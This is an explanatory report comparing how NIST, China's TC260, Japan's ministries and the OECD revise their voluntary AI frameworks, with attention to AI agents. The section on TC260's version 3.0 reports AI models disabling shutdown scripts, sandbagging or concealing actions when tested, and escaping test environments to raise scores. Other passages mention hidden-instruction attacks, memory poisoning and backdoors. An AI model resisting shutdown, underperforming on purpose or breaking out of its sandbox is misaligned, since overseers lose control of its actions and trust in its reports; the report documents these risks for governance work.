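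### How profiles extend the framework

Profiles add detail that the framework leaves out by explaining how to apply its four functions in one setting. In its roadmap, NIST suggests possible subjects, including hiring, lending, cloud services and large language models, and encourages other organisations to write their own profiles.

The most important example is the Generative AI Profile. NIST started a public working group on generative AI in June 2023, five months after publishing the framework, and the group grew to more than 2,500 members. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave NIST 270 days to produce a generative AI companion to the framework. NIST released a draft on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June. According to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency published the final profile on 26 July, the 270th day.

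The technology had already prompted NIST to start work, and the order set a deadline for finishing it. Without the deadline, the profile would probably have taken longer, judging by how long NIST has taken to produce comparable documents.

The profile describes twelve risks that generative AI either creates or makes worse. One is "confabulation", in which a model confidently presents false information. NIST lists suggested actions against these risks under the framework's numbered subcategories. For confabulation, for example, the actions under Measure include checking the sources and citations in a system's answers before and after release. This advice is much more specific than anything in the 2023 text.

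The number of suggested actions fell from more than 400 in the draft to just over 200 in the final version. The cut is hard to trace to particular comments, but it probably helped small organisations more than any single addition could have. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, was broadly content with the draft, calling it "a strong foundation" for further work (SIIA, 2024). SIIA had ties to NIST as a member of a consortium that NIST had set up to help with AI safety.

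*NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, included harsher criticism of NIST's treatment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. NIST had cited research by RAND, a policy research organisation, which found that the models of the day gave attackers no more help than a web search. The critic pointed out that this result applied only to models that people use through a company's online service. The company can refuse requests or cut off a user, but it cannot do so once people have downloaded a model. In the final profile, NIST kept the finding but limited it to the models available at the time of the studies.

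That qualification matters more as the text ages. In June 2026, NIST's page still offered the July 2024 profile, whose evidence on weapons came from models that were by then at least two years old. A profile is easier to revise than the main framework, but it still becomes outdated if no one revises it.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The profile stayed in place because NIST had issued it as its own publication and it did not depend on the order. It gained some legal weight in January 2026, when a Texas AI law took effect. The law cites the profile by its full title and offers companies a defence if they substantially comply with the latest version.

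On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note, an outline that comes before a draft, for its next planned profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile will point infrastructure operators to specific practices to consider when they use AI. In June 2026, the framework's page listed no profile for agents, though the infrastructure profile could presumably cover an agent that controls part of a power grid.

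NIST writes profiles of its other frameworks too. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the agency's cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST published it as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, with 45 days for comment. A power company with an AI system may therefore need two general frameworks and three profiles. Singapore places the same burden on companies with complicated systems, although NIST's numbered subcategories make it easier to see how a profile fits its parent framework.

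### Two instructions from the White House

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, according to NIST's *Executive Summary*, an online excerpt with a note about the framework's revision. The instruction appears in a part of the plan about free speech and American values.

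The easiest of these references to find is under Govern, where NIST asks organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risk. It makes the practical argument that people with varied backgrounds and expertise will notice different ways a system could fail. A subcategory under Measure asks organisations to assess the environmental impact of training and running models, a subject at least close to climate change. Misinformation features more in the Generative AI Profile, under the heading "information integrity". NIST describes the instruction as applying to the framework, and it is unclear whether it also covers the profile.

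Contested political language can reasonably be left out of a document meant for every kind of organisation. People disagree about what counts as misinformation, and a company may not want to take sides in order to follow a guide to risk management. But deleting the word "misinformation" does not affect what models can do. A bank still has to worry about a fake video of its chief executive announcing that it has run out of money. The instruction also does not cover harmful bias, which the framework treats separately. An employer that stops seeking diverse teams would still have reason to test whether its recruitment software wrongly rejects older applicants.

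The second instruction, an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the administration presented a voluntary accord with AI companies the same day, and that the vice president praised working with those companies rather than regulating them. The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged.

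Agencies adopted the term quickly. By 30 September, one day after the order, NIST had revised its general web page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017). The page's menu still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" under the new heading. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also uses the term. Its guide for examiners covers banks' use of "Super Intelligence (SI)" in lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service (OCC, 2026).

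This is confusing because AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, and the official term now also covers a modest program that flags suspicious card payments. Companies outside the United States and most companies inside it will keep writing "AI". The renaming also creates work for anyone who cites NIST's documents by title, as the Texas legislature did.

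### From AI RMF 1.0 to SI RMF 2.0

NIST did not publish version 2.0 of the framework in spring 2026, although many web pages say it did. Its main page said in June 2026 that version 1.0 "is being revised", and in August its online resource centre still described a revised version as in progress.

In a notice dated 9 December, NIST (2026) announced a draft of the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", called it the successor to AI RMF 1.0 and asked for public comment. The illustration in the notice still shows the four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A company that has organised its policies around them should therefore be able to keep that structure, unless NIST changes the functions before the final version.

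The draft appeared 504 days after the AI Action Plan and 71 days after the order on naming. It came well before the formal review that NIST had expected by 2028, and the comments on the draft could reasonably serve as that review. Under NIST's numbering rules, deleting a few references would have justified only version 1.1. NIST chose 2.0, which marks a major revision, though the new name may also have influenced that choice.

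Both policy and technology create pressure for revision. A change is a response to new capabilities if NIST would have needed it under any president. The new title and the deletions that the White House ordered don't meet this criterion. Guidance on what an agent may do without approval would meet it, because companies now have software that can take actions, which most of them did not have in 2023.

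Before NIST released the draft, it had gathered plenty of public comment on how to secure agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarised the replies. Respondents said organisations could not rely on the model to refuse harmful requests. Many wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity, limited permissions and credentials that a company can cancel at machine speed. They broadly agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines were the right foundation but incomplete for agents. IMDA likewise strengthened its advice on agent identity in May.

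Several of these respondents have a commercial interest in the answer. Okta, which asked for agents to have "first-class digital identities", sells identity management software. Many of IMDA's contributors also have a commercial interest, but NIST's respondents made their requests in public filings, so readers can check what each one asked for.

Policy and capability changes are sometimes hard to separate as reasons for an update. On 14 May 2026 NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents, with more than 400 participants. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a federal directive prompted the work, and the bulletin links to the AI Action Plan, which also told NIST to delete words from the framework. But the participants discussed attacks on AI systems, malfunctions and unintended actions, which any administration would have had to deal with. NIST now plans to update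 its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

### Dated editions of the attack taxonomy

NIST has kept its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning more current than the framework. The taxonomy classifies attacks on AI systems and possible defences. An attacker might, for instance, corrupt a model's training data or hide instructions in a web page that an agent will read. The 2023 edition, published in January 2024, already covered generative AI, six months before the Generative AI Profile did. The next edition followed in March 2025.

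NIST released the draft 2026 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) on 9 November. The new edition focuses on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them, according to the accompanying bulletin (NIST, 2026). NIST's staff drew on published research, conversations with specialists and their own experiments. Comments close on 18 December, after 39 days.

This edition was prompted mainly by new capabilities. Agents give attackers opportunities that chatbots do not, so the taxonomy needed new entries. The renaming also affected this edition. The text refers to "Agentic SI Systems", and the report belongs to a new numbered series, whereas earlier editions had "AI" in their number. The keywords on its publication page still include "artificial intelligence", which will help people who search by the usual name.

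A year in the edition number also lets anyone who cites the 2025 edition in 2027 see that it may be out of date, which they could not tell from "version 1.0". But the label does not guarantee an edition every year. The draft of the 2026 edition came about nineteen months after the previous one, and the final text may well appear in 2027.

NIST could not update the whole framework this way. The taxonomy is a reference work for specialists, and a new entry for an attack on agents does not require a hospital to rewrite its policies. An annual edition of the framework would force thousands of organisations to check their procedures every year, often for little benefit. NIST could more easily issue dated editions of its profiles. A "2026 edition" of the Generative AI Profile could replace the old evidence on weapons without changing the four functions.

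### What open comment gains and what it costs

NIST developed version 1.0 over eighteen months through an unusually public process. It began with a formal request for information in July 2021, then took comments on a concept paper and two full drafts. It also held three workshops and many smaller meetings.

Because NIST published two drafts, people could check whether it had acted on feedback. In a comment on the second draft, Eth called it "quite good" and an improvement on the first. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, submitted *Comment to NIST on the AI Risk Management Framework*. The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit, commented on the second draft of the framework and the first draft of the Playbook. None of these commenters sold AI agents, whereas almost all the commenters in Singapore deploy or sell them.

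NIST also posts the comments on its website, which IMDA does not do. A patient reader can compare them with the next draft to see which suggestions NIST adopted, but will find it harder to learn why NIST rejected others. American agencies generally have to respond to significant comments when they make binding regulations, but NIST has no such duty when it writes voluntary guidance. A short published response to the main objections would help here too.

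Public comment accounts for some of the delay, but less than one might expect. The table compares how long NIST took to finalize full drafts.

| Document | Full draft | Final text | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | 17 March 2022 (first of two) | 26 January 2023 | 315 |
| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | 8 August 2023 | 26 February 2024 | 202 |
| Generative AI Profile | 29 April 2024 | 26 July 2024 | 88 |
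| Privacy Framework 1.1 | 14 April 2025 | 8 December 2026 | 603 |
| SI RMF 2.0 | 9 December 2026 | Open for comment | |

The Privacy Framework helps organisations manage risks from their use of personal data. NIST (2026) finalised version 1.1 one day before it announced the draft SI framework, and *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes version 1.1's new attention to AI and automated decisions. NIST took comments on the draft of version 1.1 for 60 days and published the final text almost eighteen months after comments closed. For the Generative AI Profile, it took comments for 34 days and published the final text 54 days after they closed. The comment period was therefore a small part of the twenty-month wait for version 1.1. Some drafts need more revision than others, but the Generative AI Profile also had a presidential deadline,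 which probably explains much of the difference.

The revision of the AI framework fits this pattern. NIST took 504 days from the White House's instruction to release a draft for public comment. It also considered more than a year of feedback before it released the draft of the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, according to Control Engineering's *NIST drafts major update to its widely used cybersecurity framework*. The dates on that draft, which NIST (2023) later withdrew in favour of the final version, show that the remaining work took under seven months.

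NIST will publish the final SI framework in late June 2027 if it works as quickly as it did on the Cybersecurity Framework, or in August 2028 if it keeps to the pace of the Privacy Framework. A company that deploys agents today cannot wait for either date and would do better to use the draft as provisional advice, much as companies in Singapore used version 1.0 of the agentic framework.

Open comment also has little influence over changes that come from policy. NIST is part of the executive branch, so it cannot go back to saying "AI" just because most commenters prefer it, and it is unlikely to restore references that the White House told it to remove. Commenters have much more influence over technical advice, such as how to test an agent or limit its access to a payment system, so they would do better to focus on that.

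The White House has been more secretive about another voluntary framework, for testing frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finalised it in August 2026 but had not released it. Secrecy may have saved some time, and there may be good reasons to withhold details of tests for dangerous abilities. But without the text, outside researchers cannot point out a missing risk or a weak test, as the critic of the draft Generative AI Profile did.

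## China and Japan: a new version about once a year

China and Japan each publish a new version of their main voluntary AI framework about once a year. China's AI Safety Governance Framework appeared in September 2024, September 2025 and September 2026, and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, March 2025 and March 2026. Both countries revise the existing text, whereas Singapore wrote a separate framework for agents and NIST did not change its main text for almost four years. The timing of each revision depends largely on the calendar, and the drafters then work out what changes the past year's technology requires.

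### Who writes China's framework

China's framework comes from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, known as TC260. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the country's most influential AI standards body. TC260 works on the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and issues binding rules on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the annual updates help the administration use TC260's technical expertise to keep its influence over AI policy.

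Different state bodies have organised the drafting. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, led the work on version 2.0, according to a translation of the official notice in GMT8 Press' *Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework" 2.0 released*. It brought in AI institutions, research institutes and companies, and Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgments. The notice for version 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), instead names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the Cyberspace Administration's own data and technology centre, and unnamed institutes and companies.

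TC260 probably did not open any of the three versions to public comment. The notice for 3.0 says who guided and drafted the text but mentions no comment stage. Open Legal Blog Archive's *New AI Safety Governance Framework Unveiled* (2025) pointed out that the text of 2.0 was not yet public when officials announced it. In version 1.0, TC260 had promised to "invite all stakeholders to refine the governance framework". It does consult the public on other documents, and in January 2026 it released a draft practice guide on securing AI applications, *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), for comment. A company outside the drafting group could presumably write to the committee, but it had no draft of the next framework version to write about.

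The three versions came out on 9 September 2024, 15 September 2025 and 14 September 2026, each during China's annual cybersecurity week. The gaps between them were 371 and 364 days.

### What stayed and what TC260 added

All three versions of TC260's framework classify the risks of AI, give technical responses to them, and then give governance measures for companies, government agencies and others. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), for example, includes the risk that AI could help non-experts make biological weapons. The technical responses are to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of the training set and to get better at tracing what customers use an AI system for.

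| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Four | Five, with a new one on trustworthy use and loss of control | Five |
| Main classes of risk | From the technology itself and from its use | Both of these, plus wider effects on society | The same three, with separate entries for agents and robots |
| Grading of risks | None | Five levels | An appendix on grading |
| Safety guidelines | By audience, such as developers or general users | By stage of a system's life | By stage of a system's life |

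Much of the risk list has barely changed. In the entry on robustness, TC260 still explains, in nearly the same words, that large neural networks can fail in changing conditions or under attack. It also still blames certain countries for using export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software, which is as much a complaint about trade policy as a safety risk.

Some of the additions partly rearrange earlier material. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 2.0 extended the framework to "derivative" risks, such as effects on employment and ethics. But version 1.0 already had a group of ethical risks, which included discrimination and changing attitudes to employment. TC260 gave these risks a more prominent place in version 2.0.

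Risk grading was a more substantial addition. Version 1.0 gave no method for deciding which systems needed the most care. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the five levels introduced in 2025 and a national standard on grading that was then in preparation. In version 3.0, TC260 grades a system by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates, then matches safeguards to the grade. For example, a highly autonomous system that controls electricity for a whole province would rate high on all three measures, while a program that suggests captions for one shop's photographs would rate low.

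TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is also the version that covers agents in detail. It sorts their risks into four groups: identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool use, and memory. If an office uses an agent to order supplies, an attacker could steal the agent's login, or the agent could misunderstand a request and order the wrong goods. A tool it uses to compare prices could return false figures, and someone could plant a fake supplier in its memory. TC260 has a separate list of risks for "embodied AI", such as robots, because their mistakes can injure people.

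An appendix sets out a framework for managing the risks of agents. It is nine pages long in the Chinese text, while the appendix on grading is three and the one on trustworthy AI is two. Singapore published similar material as a companion framework. TC260 put it in the main document, so readers don't have to work out how two frameworks fit together, but a company with a simple scoring model has nine more pages that don't apply to it.

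### Why TC260 revised it in 2026

In the preface to 3.0, most of TC260's reasons for the revision concern what AI can now do. Models have become better at planning long tasks, remembering long contexts and reasoning through complicated problems. Agents can plan, use tools and work across several applications, and they have reached the public in products such as personal assistants and "agent phones". TC260 describes the overall change as a move from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

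It describes two consequences for security. AI has made cyberattacks more automated and easier to run on a large scale, which upsets the balance between attackers and defenders. AI systems are also more closely connected to the physical world now, so a security failure online can cause damage offline.

The last reason is more speculative. TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development, as models learn to optimise and repeatedly improve themselves. It asks whether the speed and direction of progress could escape human prediction and control. Thorbecke (2026) cites this warning in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, arguing that the United States and China should slow their race and let companies and researchers share safety information directly. TC260's preface is more cautious, calling for attention and vigilance but setting no threshold at which a developer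 should stop.

### Loss of control in three versions

Version 1.0 listed loss of control last among its risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. TC260 placed it "in the future" and described AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans. It classed this as an ethical risk, but the first technical response it gave for ethical risks, filtering training data and verifying outputs, would do little to stop a system that was already copying itself.

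In version 2.0, TC260 made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles and supported it with an addendum on trustworthy AI that requires ultimate human control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, according to China Daily. His commentary appeared on the Cyberspace Administration's website, so its praise is unsurprising, but the text did change in the way he described.

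By version 3.0, the subject appears in several parts of the document. The principle on loss of control now specifically addresses the behaviour of agents and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. TC260 also lists "behaviour that departs from expectations" alongside hallucination among the risks of models themselves, treating it as a fault of existing technology. A model pursuing a goal may take permissions it was not given, get around safeguards, deceive its testers or refuse instructions.

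A box gives three examples from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script so they could keep working after a user told them to shut down. Some detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of a test environment to improve their score and got into real systems. TC260 names no model or company, so readers cannot look up the incidents to judge how serious they were.

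Still, engineers can use this version in a way they could not use the first, because a company can test whether its agent stops when told to, whereas nobody knows how to test whether a program has become self-aware. The guidance on testing still lags behind the list of risks. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the state broadcaster's website 央广网, Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre said that China urgently needs regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to check the strength of safety guardrails.

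### Japan's two ministries

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (the economy ministry) and Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (the communications ministry) share responsibility for the country's guidelines. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) describes the guidelines as continuously updated. The main text covers what AI is, what kind of society Japan wants from it, and what developers, providers and users should each do. Longer appendices explain how to do it, with checklists, hypothetical cases and examples from real companies.

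According to Kitahama's *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026), the ministries published version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. That was the last day of the Japanese fiscal year, and they organise the whole update as one fiscal year's work.

Japan's communications and economy ministries each have their own group of experts working on the guidelines. *令和７年度の活動について* (総務省, 2026), a briefing by the communications ministry's secretariat, explains that the ministry's AI governance group does most of the detailed work and a parent council approves the important decisions, including the content of each update. The consultancy PwC supports both ministries as a contractor, and Japan's AI Safety Institute also takes part.

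The governance group met in December 2025 and February 2026, then jointly with the parent council on 12 March. The minutes of that last meeting, 総務省's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026), list 36 members or their stand-ins at a 90-minute online session, which was probably too large and too short for detailed redrafting. Observers came from across the government, including the agencies for consumer affairs, competition, privacy and finance.

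The ministries also surveyed businesses and studied developments in AI governance. 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), their joint summary of the update, mentions no open comment period for version 1.2. It does list the main opinions from experts and businesses beside the changes the ministries planned in response, though it does not attribute each opinion to a person. One opinion was that concrete examples of risks and countermeasures would help businesses. IMDA gave readers no comparable list of opinions and responses for its revision in May.

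### What Japan added on agents

Version 1.2 defines an AI agent as a system that senses its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a particular goal. It also defines "physical AI", which takes in information through sensors and acts on the world through motors or other machinery. The ministries added risks as well as benefits, such as relieving labour shortages and helping with care work.

The new risks include unintended actions, attacks hidden in ordinary language, and agents sending internal data to outside systems. The ministries divide the precautions by role. A company that sells a travel-booking agent should limit the systems the agent can connect to, give it the fewest permissions it needs, and build in points where a person decides. The customer should regularly check the record of what the agent did. The developer of the underlying model should keep the data it handles to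 a minimum.

According to one note for developers, a language model that gives reasons for a decision is producing plausible reasons rather than reporting its internal logic. An auditor would therefore be mistaken to treat an agent's explanation as a record of how it decided.

The ministries treat "agentic AI" as distinct from "AI agent", but in version 1.2 they gave it only a footnote and a warning that it could amplify risks. They planned to add a definition and specific risks from the next fiscal year, after consulting outside literature. Postponing the definition is reasonable while the term's meaning is unsettled, but on a yearly schedule the additions will probably not arrive until March 2027. A company already running a large system of agents has to make its decisions before then.

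Other changes would have been useful even without agents. A company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for its own purpose) and then offers it to customers now counts as both developer and provider. A company that uses a coding assistant to build a system and supplies that system to others counts as both user and provider. The ministries also moved discriminatory output from the technical risks to the ethical and legal ones, because whether an output is discriminatory depends on more than the technology.

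They recognised that the guidelines were becoming too long for beginners. The economy ministry drafted a user's guide for readers such as local governments and small firms, and the communications ministry planned a chatbot to help people find the relevant passages.

### What a yearly rhythm achieves

A fixed schedule lets companies set aside time to compare their procedures with the new version, each September in China and each April in Japan. Wen described China's approach as "small steps, fast running" in an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

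The content of a new version is harder to predict than its date. Chinese companies outside the drafting group had no public draft to prepare from, and in 2025 the announcement came before the text. In Japan, the experts and the observing agencies saw a summary of the changes 19 days before publication. Version numbers are also little help in judging how much has changed. TC260 raises the first number every year while keeping the same core logic, but Japan's ministries raised only the second number when they added agents and robots.

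The larger weakness of a yearly schedule is that new technology can appear at any point in the cycle. OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Singapore's IMDA examined in a case study, came out in November 2025, two months after China's version 2.0. China's version 3.0 followed about ten months after OpenClaw's release, while Japan's version 1.2 happened to arrive after only four. If OpenClaw had appeared in April 2026, Japanese users would have waited almost a year for the next edition, and Chinese users only five months.

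Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told 央广网, China National Radio's website, that China's approach keeps the framework developing along with the technology. A text updated once a year can't do that alone, but Li also described tests whose content and scope change as the technology does. These tests can be updated faster because changing them doesn't require reissuing the whole framework.

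### What covers the months between versions

China also used several other instruments between versions 2.0 and 3.0. TC260's draft practice guide of January 2026 advised on securing AI applications, and its drafters included large banks, hospital statisticians at the national health commission, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. On 10 February the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, updated its safety benchmark. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the new tests cover deception and loss of control, so the academy had begun testing for some of the behaviour that TC260 described seven months later.

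The government also issued policy opinions on agents in 2026, which Sinocism has translated. The opinions define agents by their ability to perceive, remember, decide, interact and act, and are meant to standardise their use and encourage innovation. Companies therefore had an official definition before version 3.0 came out.

Binding rules fill some of the gaps. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that address AI took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*. On 10 April, the Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions and similar services, in force from 15 July. The agencies narrowed or clarified several provisions of the December 2025 draft and strengthened protections for children, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out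 AI agent threats*.

That regulation went from draft to final text in about four months and took effect three months later. It was quicker than the yearly framework and more open, because outsiders could compare the draft with the final text. Its subject was much narrower, which must have helped it move quickly. Even so, it is an exception to the usual claim that voluntary guidance moves faster than binding rules.

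The line between voluntary and binding rules is also less firm in China than the word "voluntary" implies. Wen says that version 3.0 is not mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. A company that ignored its advice on agents would break no rule, but it might have to explain itself to a regulator.

Japan relies more on additional guidance. The communications ministry has guidelines on technical measures for AI security, and the Digital Agency has guidelines on how government bodies should buy and use generative AI. The AI Safety Institute publishes guides to evaluating systems and to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Japan also has an AI law, but its title is about promoting research, development and use. In version 1.2 the ministries added references to the law and to several of these documents, so each annual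 edition is partly a list of what other bodies have published since the last one.

A small firm may not find those documents before the directory appears. The chatbot is a rule-based program that retrieves information from the guidelines. The communications ministry could help by revising the chatbot's questions and answers without reopening the guidelines, but it planned to consider doing so only from the following fiscal year.

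## The OECD and the G7: revision by agreement among governments

The OECD needs its 38 member countries to agree before it changes its AI Principles, whereas Japan's ministries can revise their guidelines every March on their own. The OECD has changed the Principles twice since 2019, in November 2023 and May 2024. It also runs a questionnaire for AI companies, which is much easier to change. In May 2026 it issued a new version with questions about agents, which the Principles do not mention. NIST similarly supplements its general framework with profiles, but it uses them to advise companies on what to do, while the OECD uses its questionnaire mostly to find out what companies already do.

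### Principles, a code and a questionnaire

The Principles are part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Five are for everyone who builds or uses AI and cover well-being, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. The other five are for governments and include investing in research and preparing workers for changes in the labour market. A recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD expects adhering countries to do their best to carry it out. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed the Principles after the 2024 update.

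In October 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, wrote a code of conduct for a narrower audience, organisations that develop advanced AI. The Hiroshima Process code has 11 actions, which Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* describes as high-level principles rather than specific requirements. The G7 called the code a living document, but companies still report against the same 11 actions three years later.

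At first, nobody had a systematic way to tell whether companies followed the code. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to develop one (*Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process*, 2024). The OECD wrote a voluntary questionnaire, which it calls a reporting framework, and publishes companies' answers in full. It launched version 1 on 7 February 2025, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that had promised to take part (Digital Policy Alert, *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, 2025).

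Suppose a company sells an assistant that pays household bills. Under the Principles, people should be able to override the assistant if it risks causing undue harm. Under the code, the developer of the underlying model should assess and manage its risks. The OECD asks the company in the questionnaire whether a person must approve sensitive actions, which might include an unusually large payment.

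### The new definition of an AI system

The definition of an AI system determines what the Principles apply to. The OECD has published the 2019 definition with the 2023 edits marked.

| Part of the definition | 2019 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| How the system works | No mention of input | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
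| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| What the outputs can influence | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Differences between systems | "varying levels of autonomy" | "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The OECD added "content" to cover generative AI. Image generators fit the 2019 wording poorly, because a picture is not a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. A lawyer could still have argued that the wording already covered language models, because they predict the next word. The OECD describes the edit as a clarification.

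Dropping "human-defined" also suits generative models. Nobody writes down a chatbot's objective for each conversation, and the model learns much of its behaviour from its training data. The phrase about input covers prompts that people type and data from other machines, and "adaptiveness" covers systems that keep changing after release. The switch from "real" to "physical" brought the wording into line with other international texts and had little to do with generative AI.

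Both versions of the definition cover systems that act with some autonomy and make decisions that affect their surroundings, so agents did not require a new one. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* bases its analysis of agents on the existing wording.

The OECD's Digital Policy Committee approved the draft definition on 16 October 2023, and the Council, the organisation's governing body, adopted it on 8 November, 343 days after the release of ChatGPT. The OECD attributes the timing to a "window of opportunity", probably the chance to include the same definition in other texts under negotiation. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the updated wording, according to the OECD (2024).

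This success makes another change to the OECD's definition less attractive, because those texts would keep the 2023 version until their own lawmakers or signatories amended them. Something similar has already happened with NIST's 2023 framework, which lists the outputs of AI in almost the same words as the OECD's 2019 definition and so lacks "content", which the OECD added in 2023.

### The five-year review

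A deadline set in 2019 prompted the May 2024 revision. When the Council adopted the Principles that year, it told the Digital Policy Committee to report on them within five years. In December 2023 the OECD sent a questionnaire to the government delegates in its working party on AI, asking whether the Principles were still relevant and what made them hard to apply. The report is dated 24 April 2024, and ministers adopted the revised text on 3 May. Nine days is too short to negotiate a text among 38 countries, so the delegates must have settled most of it beforehand.

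In the OECD report, the committee judged the Principles "fit for purpose overall" but proposed several updates, many prompted by generative AI. Under the revised text, organisations should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression. The text also covers misuse, such as forging a receipt with an image generator, and adds that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways. This last addition applies to agents at least as well as to chatbots, though the OECD did not give agents as the reason for it.

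Some of the other changes responded to policy developments. The Council added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability and, because so many countries were now writing AI rules, urged governments to make those rules work together. It also moved the passages on tracing a system's data and decisions, and on risk management, to the principle on accountability.

The main complaint, raised by some governments, was that the Principles were too general to turn into practical measures. These governments asked for more specific advice on generative AI and on sectors such as healthcare and finance. The Council could not fit that much detail into ten principles, so it told the committee to "develop and iterate" practical guidance as circumstances change. The committee can update this guidance without reopening the Principles.

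### Who has to agree

A change to the Principles passes through the working party and the Digital Policy Committee before it reaches the Council. Under the OECD's founding convention, the Council makes recommendations by agreement of all members. A member can abstain without stopping the others, but an objection blocks the text. Non-members that have adhered to the Principles, such as Singapore and Brazil, have no vote in the Council.

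Agreement has probably become harder since 2024. The United States accepted the new language on misinformation that year, but the White House has since told NIST to drop references to misinformation and climate change. If the OECD reopened the Principles to cover AI agents, it might also have to defend the passages on misinformation and the environment. No single government can delete those passages now, because revisions require agreement.

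The next report to the Council is due by May 2029, and later ones may be up to ten years apart. The Council can act sooner, as it did with the definition in 2023, but it had made no further revision by September 2026.

### Version 2.0 of the questionnaire

The OECD replaced the questionnaire after 475 days, partly because the answers were hard to compare. Most of the 39 questions in version 1, formally called the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, were open, so one company could write a page about its tests where another wrote a sentence. Brookings studied the first round of reports and found that this flexibility allowed many kinds of organisation to take part but limited comparison. It also found that companies needed more certainty about who the reports were for.

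Low participation was another reason. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 25 participating organisations on 1 May 2026, almost fifteen months after the launch. In February 2026, ministers at a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, which is now part of the OECD's work, listed wider participation in the framework among their priorities (OECD). They listed the study of agents as a separate priority, but the OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* had already recommended that the framework cover agents and threats to the security of models.

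The OECD consulted mainly the kinds of organisation that would fill in the form, which, like the companies that Singapore consulted, had little reason to ask for questions they would find awkward to answer. It interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants and held a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025 with people from several sectors (OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework*). It then tested the new version with organisations from seven countries and took advice from individual experts (OECD (2026)). Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, says that it contributed to the second version (OECD's *HAIP transforming transparency from AI compliance burden to competitive advantage*).

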